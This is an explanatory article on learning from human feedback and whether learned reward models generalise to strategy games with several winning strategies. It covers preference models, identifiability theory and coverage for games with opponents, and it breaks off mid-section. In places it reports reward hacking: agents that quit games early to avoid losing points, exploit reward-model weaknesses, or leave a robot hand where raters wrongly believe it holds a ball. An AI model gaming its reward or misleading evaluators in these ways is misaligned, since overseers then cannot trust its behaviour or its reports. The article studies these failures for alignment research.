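# Whether training on human feedback generalises across environments with several winning strategies

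## How agents learn from human feedback, and why several winning strategies make it harder

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer program on people's judgements of its behaviour, rather than on a score written by a programmer, as older methods do. People watch what the program does in a game, a robot simulation or a conversation, and indicate which behaviour they prefer. A learning system uses those judgements to estimate what the people want, and the program then learns to score highly on that estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) traces the approach to two research groups that proposed it independently in 2011. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes it as the primary way companies adapt large language models before release.

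Many of the tasks on which researchers first showed that the method works have one recognisable kind of good behaviour, such as a simulated robot running forward without falling over. In a strategy game such as a war game, a player may win by attacking early or by building up an economy and attacking late, and the better choice may depend on the map or on what the opponent does. It is an open question whether feedback that produces good behaviour on simple tasks also produces strong play in such environments. The answer depends a good deal on which result is meant to carry over, because there are several that might or might not.

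### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the program that acts is the agent, and the game or world it acts in is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for every available action. A trajectory is the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. In the notation of Kaufmann and colleagues, for a trajectory τ of H steps,

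R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

where s is a state, a is an action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

What an agent learns therefore depends on its reward. Chess has a built-in reward, winning, but tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg do not, and a programmer who writes a reward for such a task will usually leave gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that pursued intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. This is usually called reward hacking. Human feedback is attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor demonstrate.

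### The loop of comparisons, reward model and policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that most later work follows. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that a second neural network, the reward model, predicts. The agent never sees the environment's own score.
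2. Software picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent trajectories and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equally good, or declares them impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far. Ties count half for each clip, and the algorithm discards the pairs that the person could not compare.

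The link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual answers most probable.

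The formula uses only the difference between two clips' scores, so adding a constant to every clip's score changes nothing. The size of that difference depends on how often people choose one clip over the other. If 99 raters in 100 choose A, the scores end up far apart, even if all 99 thought A was only slightly better.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. They trained several reward models on different samples of the data and averaged their outputs. They also asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though in some tasks this selection method made the results worse. The clips lasted one to two seconds and each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed at most a few hours of human time. With that much feedback, agents learned most of the Atari games and simulated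 robot movements in the study.

In this loop, people judge the agent while it is still learning. When the agent finds a behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly, a rater soon sees clips of it and can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues found that this interactive feedback improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

### Comparisons and evaluative feedback

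A person can also give evaluative feedback, which means praising, blaming or rating what the agent has just done without comparing it to anything else. Two well-known methods, TAMER and COACH, interpret this feedback differently. TAMER treats it as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run, assuming good play afterwards. COACH treats it as an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour, so a person may praise an action when the agent is a beginner but not once the action has become routine.

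Ratings can carry more information than comparisons because they can express how much better one thing is, but they are harder to give consistently. Casper and colleagues note that human scores are often poorly calibrated and differ between raters, and that scoring takes more effort than choosing between two examples. Comparisons avoid most of these problems but don't record how strongly a rater prefers one option. In their example, raters always score action A as 1. They score action B as 10 on 40% of occasions and 0 on the other 60%, when they overlook its value. Action B averages 4 but loses 60% of its pairwise comparisons with A. A slow strategy has the same disadvantage if raters notice its merits only occasionally.

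Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people also struggle to compare clips when the trajectories start from different conditions or involve different tasks, and both are common in a game with many maps and many plans. Short clips add to the difficulty. A rater can tell from two seconds of video whether a robot walks well, but can tell almost nothing about whether a player will win from two seconds of that player building a granary, unless the rater already knows the strategy and can guess where it leads.

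### The hope that the method would scale

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at DeepMind, argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this kind of training could extend from games to the tasks people care about. They observed that games make good benchmarks because they have a score or a winner, while software engineering and running a business have neither. They proposed training a reward model to learn what to achieve and, separately, a policy to learn how to achieve it.

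The programme of Leike and colleagues depends on two assumptions: that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. If evaluation is easier, a person can train an agent to do things the person cannot do, and agents trained on simpler tasks can help the person judge harder ones. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modelling. In their example, a person trains an agent to write a fantasy novel. Grading whole novels is slow, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop, and each of those jobs is simpler than writing the book.

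Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed, and they left open whether mistakes by the simpler agents would grow as the tasks became harder. They also noted that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. They hoped the procedure would scale, with new feedback at each stage. They did not predict that a reward model from an easy game would keep working in a hard one, and people who cite the paper for that stronger claim overstate its position.

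Leike and colleagues cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo made in its match against a human champion. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. The researchers wanted agents to find moves like that and to avoid exploiting bugs in the simulator, but the two can look alike to a rater because both are strange behaviour that scores well. When a game has several winning strategies, a reward model trained on the judgements of people who know one good strategy may give another a low score because it is unfamiliar to them.

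### Four kinds of generalisation

Claims that feedback training "generalises" can refer to at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The mildest form of generalisation is to new levels of the same game, where the rules and the goal stay fixed but the map or the starting position changes. The agent encounters states that were absent from its training, as does the reward model if it is still in use.

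Transferring what an agent has learned to harder or different tasks is more difficult. The new game may last longer, offer more choices or have a different goal, so a sign of success in the old task may mean little in the new one. For example, collecting coins might correlate with winning in a short game but waste time in a long one.

New opponents are a separate problem because they react to what the agent does. Even with a flawless reward and a fixed map, a policy can lose to a style of play that was absent from its training. Casper and colleagues cite several cases in which superhuman policies failed badly against adversaries built to exploit them. More feedback about the goal would not have prevented these failures, because the goal was already clear.

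The retraining test evaluates the reward model alone. Researchers freeze a finished reward model and use it to train a new agent from scratch. If the intended behaviour comes back, the reward model has probably captured something about the task. If it does not, the original agent may have done well only because raters kept correcting the reward model during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al.) reproduces an experiment on three Atari games in which the reward predicted by a frozen model rose during training while the real score collapsed. One of the three was Hero, which the paper also lists among the games where the learned reward tracked the true score well. Good agreement on the states one agent visited had not prevented a new agent from finding states where the reward model was wrong.

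Moving from simple to strategic environments by definition means harder tasks, and it almost always means new opponents. It also means new levels when the map determines which strategy wins. Retraining is involved when somebody reuses an old reward model to train a stronger agent. It is worth testing in any case, because it helps show whether the reward model has captured what wins or a policy just happened to train well.

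Generalisation also depends on what the developer carries over to the new environment, which could be the trained policy, the reward model or only the training procedure. The Atari and robot results of Christiano and colleagues are evidence about the procedure, since raters gave new comparisons for every task.

### Rush, build and blend

A toy example with invented numbers shows how several winning strategies affect a reward model. In a simple war game, let x be the share of early resources that a player spends on an army, with the rest going to the economy. A player can win by spending everything on the army (x = 1, a rush) or everything on the economy (x = 0, a build). An even split (x = 0.5) loses because the army is too small to break through early and the economy is too small to win late.

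Raters compare recordings of rushes with recordings of builds, and 70% prefer the rush. The reward model is linear, r(x) = wx, so the difference between the two scores is w. The Bradley-Terry formula then requires

1 / (1 + exp(−w)) = 0.7, which gives w = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

The rush scores 0.85, the blend 0.42 and the build 0, so the blend, which loses, ranks above the build, which wins. The model predicts that about 60% of raters would prefer the blend to the build, although no rater has ever judged the blend.

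This error does no harm on the original map, where the agent maximises its reward by playing the rush and wins. But suppose that on a new map a shortage of iron caps army spending at x = 0.6. The agent then spends up to the cap, because that has the highest score still within reach, even though it is right next to the losing blend. The build is still available and would win, but it has the lowest score of all.

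Asking raters about the blend and using a more flexible model could both help, but neither is enough alone. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer the build to the blend, 98% prefer the rush to the blend, and each of the three pairings appears equally often in the data. A straight line cannot dip in the middle, so its slope only falls to 0.59, and the blend, at 0.29, still outranks the build. A more flexible model, such as r(x) = ax + bx(1 − x), can dip. But comparisons between rush and build fix only a, at 0.85, and leave b completely free, because x(1 − x) is zero at both ends. The blend's score then depends on the model's built-in biases.

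| Comparisons | Reward model | Rush | Blend | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush and build only | Linear | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 |
| All three pairings | Linear | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Rush and build only | Curved | 0.85 | Undetermined | 0 |
| All three pairings | Curved | 0.85 | −2.97 | 0 |

With both repairs, the reward has a peak at each end and a trough between them. On the map with little iron, the build is now the highest-scoring strategy within the agent's reach, and the agent wins. But the model ranks the rush above the build on every map, because x is its only input. Its ranking can follow the map or the opponent only if those are also inputs and raters judge games in which they vary.

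### The same problem with real people

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) gives a driving example of the blend: a user may prefer both aggressive and timid driving to something in between, which can cause an accident. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested both repairs at once on a robot arm in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*. Ten people taught the robot a kind of mini-golf by comparing shots. Each person privately scored eight targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A linear reward always has its maximum at an extreme of speed and angle, so a robot that follows one can never settle on a target in the middle. A reward that peaks in the middle is the reverse of the one in the toy war game, which dips there.

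After 15 comparisons, a flexible model that chose informative questions predicted 74% of each person's later answers on average, and people rated the resulting shots 6.9 on a nine-point scale. A linear model that also chose its questions predicted 62%, and its shots were rated 3.4. The flexible model with random questions also predicted 62%, and its shots were rated 5.1. Removing either the flexibility or the choice of questions therefore made the results considerably worse. The study was small, with two features, one action per game and no opponent for the robot. Bıyık and colleagues also say that their type of model becomes computationally heavy as the number of features grows.

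Few people now use linear reward models, and neural networks can represent a reward function with any number of peaks. But the judged behaviour may still not include the situations that a policy would meet. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that the usual networks extrapolate linearly far from their training data. Nearer the training data, if a network has seen only rushes and builds, nothing particularly leads it to predict lower reward for behaviour between the two.

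Interactive feedback should help, because an agent that wanders into the blend produces clips of it for people to judge. But it can also narrow the data. Casper and colleagues warn that when the reward model and policy train together, behaviour with an underestimated reward gradually disappears from the clips people see, and that such errors are hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. In the war game, an agent that has settled on rushing produces no more builds for people to judge. Whoever runs the training has to deliberately keep the agent producing the other strategies.

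### When the raters themselves disagree

The 70% figure is also ambiguous. Every rater might find the two strategies close and lean slightly towards the rush, or 70% of raters might always choose the rush while 30% always choose the build. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward difference of 0.85 in both cases. Real raters do disagree. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three language-model projects, and observe that current methods treat the differences as noise, so the majority's preference prevails.

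*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) shows the effect in simulation. Some simulated annotators wanted a robot to go to one goal and some to another. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model averaged the two preferences into an inaccurate reward, and where one group was larger, it learned only that group's preference. A model that first inferred the kind of user recovered both goals.

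*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) examines what sort of feedback can reveal groups of people with different preferences. Its example is a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf with some space is for cooked meals, and the shelf with plenty of space is for toys. Reasonable people choose differently, and a robot that learns one compromise reward from all of them is likely to fail. Pairwise comparisons cannot always separate the groups, however many the researchers collect. Rankings can, because one person's ranking shows which preferences go together. Building on an earlier theorem, Myers and colleagues prove that rankings of K trajectories suffice in general to recover M groups if M is at most the factorial of (K − 2)/2, rounded down. For two groups, that means ranking six trajectories at a time.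 The guarantee assumes unlimited answers from people who choose as the Bradley-Terry model's extension to rankings predicts, and people would find it hard to rank six whole strategy games.

Work on language models raises a similar complaint. For one contested prompt and response, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares 100 scores from a reward model that outputs a whole distribution with 100 from a conventional one. The first model's scores form several separate clusters, while the conventional model gives the same score every time. This is only one example, and it concerns divided verdicts on a single response, whereas rush and build are two different behaviours that the same rater can consider good. Modelling disagreement does not by itself put the trough in the right place. It also would not help where strategies beat each other in a circle, which no single score can represent.

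A simpler approach is to give each strategy its own reward model. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) learned one reward for aggressive driving and another for timid driving in a racing game. The aggressive agents attempted far more overtaking than the timid ones and finished in better positions, although they sometimes lost these gains through heavy contact and corner-cutting. Separate rewards avoid blending the strategies, but the designer has to know them beforehand, sort the feedback by strategy, and choose the policy that suits the race by some means other than the reward models.

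## Theory: when a reward learned in one environment holds in another

In the toy war game, the reward model could give the blend any score because no rater had judged it. More judgements would have fixed that problem. Other ambiguities remain however much feedback people give, because two different reward functions can fit every possible answer equally well. This is called partial identifiability. The data narrow the reward down to a set of candidates, and a learning algorithm's choice among them has nothing to do with the task.

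In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which candidate reward functions remain for each common kind of feedback, and whether they all lead to the same behaviour. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless. This is usually the case on the training map, but often not on a different one.

### Rewards that differ but agree on the best policy

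Doubling every reward obviously leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent collects a bonus when it reaches a state of higher potential and pays it back when it drops to a lower one. Along a trajectory, the bonus for entering each state cancels the charge for leaving it, so after H steps only the two ends remain:

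shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the game goes on forever and the potential is bounded, the term with γᴴ shrinks to zero. If the game can end, setting the potential of final states to zero removes the term. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this argument works for any map and any starting position.

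Suppose γ is 0.9 and owning a granary has a potential of 10. A player then earns 9 for building one, loses 1 for each later turn that it stands, and loses 10 for demolishing it. A player who builds a granary and keeps it forever gets 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 from shaping. A player who builds one and demolishes it a turn later gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A plain bonus of 9 for building would teach the agent to build and demolish in a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps in such a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, and only the discounted total cancels. It also restates the converse of the 1999 theorem, that without further assumptions about the environment, no other bonus on transitions is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

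The cancellation works only for the discount factor used in the formula. Longer games need agents that look further ahead, so a developer who moves the granary reward to a longer game might raise γ to 0.99. Building and keeping a granary now yields 9 − (0.99 + 0.98 + …) = 9 − 99 = −90, so the agent will build one only if it brings in more than 90. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a kind of demonstration leaves shaping undetermined, it cannot guarantee the right behaviour under a different discount factor, however small the difference. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

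### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and people who behave exactly as a formula predicts. Besides shaping, their results involve what this section calls redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same.

| Feedback | What it leaves undetermined |
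|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Anything that keeps the best actions best |
| Demonstrations with mistakes, where costlier mistakes are rarer | Shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of clips, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | Rewards for transitions that cannot occur |
| Comparisons of whole games, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for transitions that no game can reach |
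| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | The scale of the reward, rewards for transitions that cannot occur, and in some environments much more |

Comparisons of clips determine the reward most fully, because raters make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters prefer one clip to another shows how much the clips' rewards differ. Skalse and colleagues recover the reward of a single step by comparing it with an empty clip, which scores zero. If raters prefer the step with probability p, its reward is ln(p/(1 − p)), up to a scale factor that depends on how consistent the raters are.

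If all the clips have the same length, we cannot tell from the data whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. The constant is harmless in a game that never ends, but in one that can end early, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to stall and a negative one gives it a reason to quit.

Comparisons from raters who never make mistakes show only how they rank the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Suppose they always prefer a crushing victory to a narrow one and a narrow victory to a defeat. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 fit their answers, and so do 10, 1 and 0. A gamble with a 40% chance of a crushing victory and a 60% chance of defeat averages 4 under both sets of scores, which is worse than a certain narrow victory under the first set and better under the second. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons can be too ambiguous to determine the best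 policy even on the training map, if outcomes there depend partly on chance.

The same analysis covers evaluative feedback. Feedback that gives long-run values, as in TAMER, can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by redistribution. Feedback that measures improvement on the agent's usual behaviour, as in COACH, can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by redistribution, shaping or both.

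### Expanding to site A or site B

A small example shows why redistribution matters on a new map. On the training map, a player can fortify, which is worth 0.5, or expand, which leads to site A or site B with equal chance. One candidate reward, the even reward, gives 1 for reaching either site. The other, the lopsided reward, gives 2 for site A and nothing for site B.

| | Even reward | Lopsided reward |
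|---|---|---|
| Value of expanding on the training map | 1 | 1 |
| Value of expanding where it always leads to B | 1 | 0 |
| Value of fortifying on either map | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raters who prefer reaching A to reaching B | 50% | 88% |

On the training map, expanding is worth 1 on average under both rewards. An expert will expand in either case, and an expert who sometimes makes mistakes will make them equally often. No number of demonstrations on this map can therefore distinguish the two rewards. But on a map where expanding always leads to B, an agent with the even reward expands while an agent with the lopsided reward fortifies, so one of them is making a mistake.

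Comparisons can separate the two rewards if raters see where the expansion ended up and judge that outcome. When raters compare a clip that ends at A with a clip that ends at B, they should split evenly under the even reward. Under the lopsided reward, 1/(1 + exp(−2)) of them, or about 88%, should prefer A. A few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart. If raters judge the decision instead of the outcome, they see the same decision in both clips and split evenly, whatever the sites are worth.

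Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution becomes impossible if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, as in the notation R(s, a) of the previous section. Expanding then has a single reward, and the two candidates above become identical. But if the sites differ in value, the reward for a good site has to come a turn later, when the player is already there. If the player has no real choice to make at that point, the demonstrations still give no evidence about which site is better.

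Even comparisons cannot determine some rewards. Suppose a third site is on an island and the training map has no ships. No clip can show a player reaching the island, so any reward for doing so fits the data. The reward model will still output a number for it on a map with ships, with as little basis as it had for the unjudged blend. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible when the two environments have very different reachable states. Moving from a simple game to a strategic one, with new units and new routes to victory, is likely to be such a case.

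### How much the map has to change

The new map does not have to look very different. Skalse and colleagues prove that if feedback leaves redistribution open, the rewards that fit it include one that assigns any value at all to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof amounts to solving two equations. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards for the two sites, and suppose that on the new map the chance of reaching B is 51% instead of 50%. To make expanding look worth 1 on the training map and −1 on the new map, the rewards must satisfy

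0.5 r(A) + 0.5 r(B) = 1

0.49 r(A) + 0.51 r(B) = −1

The solution is r(A) = 101 and r(B) = −99. Two equations like these always have a solution when the probabilities differ. Skalse and Abate strengthen the result using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. After any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be distance 1 apart.

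These worst cases show that a learned reward isn't guaranteed to hold in a new environment, but they don't predict that it will fail. A reward model that scored one site at 101 and the other at −99 when expanding is worth 1 would be very strange. With the milder lopsided reward, the same change of map lowers the value of expanding only from 1 to 0.98, and the agent still expands. If the rewards stay within a modest range, a small change in the map can do only limited damage at each step. The two-site example needed a large change in the map to alter what the agent did.

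### Learning from several environments

If demonstrations on one map leave the reward ambiguous, demonstrations on a second may resolve it. The map where expanding always leads to B would distinguish the even reward from the lopsided one, because only an expert with the even reward would expand there. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the behaviour of experts who share a reward, but act in environments with different transitions, determines that reward up to a constant. It also proves that identification fails when the environment has exogenous variables, which the agent cannot influence.

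Such conditions can hold formally and still be of little practical use. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward, of 1 point per step. Actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and almost none in the other. Together the two environments formally identify the reward, but the experts' choices have so little effect there that both experts look nearly optimal even under a badly wrong reward. In a third environment, where actions determine the next state, an agent trained on the wrong reward falls about 4.8 points of return short of the best policy. The training environments therefore have to differ in ways that make the experts' choices matter.

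Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, ask which feedback a teacher should give, and in which environments, so that the learned reward also works elsewhere. The paper appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. It considers four kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations
- comparisons
- corrections, where the teacher supplies a better version of what the agent did
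- emergency stops, which count as a preference for standing still over carrying on

The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the goal. Each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities, which require the preferred trajectory to score at least as high as the alternative. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set, and a smaller set means less ambiguity about the reward.

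Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback from one environment, comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the paper treats the other three as comparisons between restricted pairs of trajectories, while ordinary comparisons can pair any two. Corrections, for instance, only compare trajectories with the same starting state. The proofs also assume that at least one comparison adds information that the other kind of feedback does not imply.

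The ranking changes when feedback is scarce. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries in a small grid world. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible set however many queries were drawn, because one demonstration rules out all the alternatives at each step. Comparisons came close only with about 15 queries or more. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger feasible sets than either. Real projects can collect only limited feedback, so the theorem alone is a weak reason to prefer comparisons.

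Their other theorem shows when a wrong reward can fit everything in one environment and fail in another. Suppose that every site on the training map has as much iron as gold, and that only gold matters, with a true weight of 2 for gold and 0 for iron. A reward with those weights swapped gives every trajectory on that map the same score as the true reward does, so no feedback collected there can expose it. On a map where some sites have only gold and others only iron, an agent with the swapped weights goes for the iron. In later experiments, a feature like iron is called a spurious cue. In general, such a wrong reward exists if the second environment allows differences between trajectories that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Larian and colleagues also computed the feasible sets for 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid, using all the optimal demonstrations in each.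 The range of feasible rewards was narrow for some layouts and wide for others.

Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), chooses the environments first and then the queries:

1. List every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could produce.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most inequalities not yet on offer from the environments already chosen. Repeat until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
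3. Within those environments, pick the piece of feedback that adds the most missing inequalities. Repeat until the feedback covers the whole list.
4. Fit a reward to the chosen feedback.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in a 6 × 6 grid world and in a maze with lava. In each domain they generated 50 environments with the same true reward and different layouts, and held out 10. They measured regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward. The baseline drew the same number of queries at random across the environments. Over 10 repetitions, HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out grid worlds with each kind of feedback and almost zero in the lava maze. The random baseline had higher regret in every case.

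With comparisons in the grid world, HSCOT used fewer environments than random teaching (6.3 against 7.2 on average), so its advantage came from which environments and queries it chose. Random comparisons did particularly badly in the lava maze, worse than random emergency stops, because two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch lava. In a strategy game, random pairs of clips could miss a rare but decisive event in the same way.

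The conditions were very favourable, however. The teacher was a program that knew the true reward and made no mistakes, and the learner had the right features from the start. Actions always had the same result, so the experiments avoided the problem that error-free comparisons have when outcomes depend on chance. The held-out environments came from the same generator as the training ones, so they tested generalisation to new levels but not to harder tasks. None of the environments had opponents. Larian and colleagues name noisy human feedback and continuous environments as the next steps.

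### Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

The rewards discussed so far fit the data perfectly. Real reward models fit it imperfectly, and developers usually judge them by their average error. Fluri and colleagues (2024) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. A reward model with low training error can lead to high regret even when the map stays the same.

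A reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy, because training the policy changes which behaviours the model has to score. Suppose that the best strategy in a game is worth 1, and that 0.1% of the recorded games show a strategy worth 0. A reward model scores every other game perfectly but gives that strategy a 10. Its average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. An agent that maximises the learned reward will nevertheless play the worthless strategy all the time, even though it was rare in the data.

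A low enough average error would prevent this mistake. For the agent to prefer a strategy that is truly worse than the best one by d, the reward model's errors on the two strategies must add up to at least d. If each strategy makes up at least a share p of the data, the average error is then at least p × d, so an average error below p × d rules the mistake out. In the example, p is 0.001 and d is 1, so the average error would have to be below 0.001, a tenth of what it was.

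This guarantee depends on coverage, which is how much the judged behaviour includes the situations a policy would meet. If a strategy never appears in the data, no error rate is low enough to guarantee that the learned reward holds for it. In a game with many possible strategies, most will be rare or absent in any recording. If the game has an opponent, the data must also include the opponent's departures from its usual play. Interactive feedback helps because a strategy's share of the data rises as soon as the agent begins to use it. A frozen reward model, like those in the Atari retraining tests, is not corrected in this way.

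Other work confirms that accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason. It proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels such that training on the first improves the true reward much more slowly than training on the second, even when the first is more accurate. The first is slower because it gives nearly the same score to everything the agent currently does, which leaves the agent little to learn from. In the war game, a reward model that ranks rush, build and blend correctly but scores all rushes alike would give almost no training signal to an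 agent that only rushes.

### Whether people meet the assumptions

The theorems assume unlimited feedback, so in practice more about the reward remains undetermined than they imply. The assumption that people behave as the formula predicts is harder to assess, because the effect of violating it depends on how their behaviour differs from the formula.

Skalse and Abate work out which violations of an algorithm's assumptions about the demonstrator are tolerable. An algorithm that assumes perfect demonstrations tolerates none, but one that assumes the usual pattern of mistakes still finds a reward whose best policy is correct on the training map, provided that the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. An expert in a simple game can meet this condition fairly easily, but even experts in a strategy game may habitually choose an inferior opening.

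Reward learning has no such tolerance for a wrong assumption about how far ahead the demonstrator looks. Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, while behavioural research finds that people discount the near future more steeply and often care about risk. This matters when one winning strategy is fast and another slow. A player who rushes out of impatience gives the same demonstrations as one who thinks rushing is the stronger strategy. An algorithm that assumes a patient player will learn a reward that favours rushing, and an agent trained on that reward will keep rushing on maps where building wins.

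Comparisons depend on raters knowing what they are looking at. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle they believed it was holding the ball. Similarly, if the recording in the two-site example stopped before the player arrived, raters could not tell A from B, and their answers would no longer distinguish the even reward from the lopsided one.

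Lang and Forré propose modelling raters' beliefs and crediting the feedback to the behaviour raters thought they saw. They treat a rater's judgement as a weighted sum of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs across all the recordings vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur in the environment. But the theorem assumes that the developer knows which features raters care about and what raters believe after each recording. Lang and Forré consider such exact knowledge unrealistic. They suggest using large pretrained models to build an approximation broad enough to contain the true beliefs, but leave testing this to future work.

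## Theory for games with opponents: what the feedback must cover

The theorems in the previous section are about a single agent. With an opponent, even a perfect reward does not determine one best policy, because the best policy depends on what the other player does.

Game theory instead uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy can be mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random between several ways of playing, with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third at equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy will on average do at least as well against any opponent, however unfamiliar, as they would at equilibrium.

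The Nash gap measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. Take each player in turn, hold everyone else's strategy fixed, and work out how much that player could gain by switching to the best reply. The gap is the sum of these gains:

Nash gap(π) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(best reply to the others) − Vᵢ(π) ]

where π is the whole set of strategies and Vᵢ is player i's expected return. Suppose that one player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the other chooses evenly, and a win is worth 1 point. The rock player cannot do any better against an even mix. The other player could win every round with paper and gain 1 point, so the gap is 1.

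### Why recordings of good play are not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked which recorded play people would have to judge for a program to learn an equilibrium. The program gets a fixed set of recordings and cannot play more games. For each pair of recordings, it also gets one comparison from each player's point of view. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage:

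- Single-policy coverage means that the judged play includes what happens when everyone follows the equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage means that it also includes what happens when any one player departs from the equilibrium, in any way, while the others stick to it.
- Uniform coverage means that it includes every combination of strategies.

Earlier researchers showed that data covering the best policy is enough when there is only one agent. The learner can be pessimistic and lower the score of any behaviour on which it has little data. The best policy is well covered, so it keeps its high score and no unfamiliar behaviour can outscore it.

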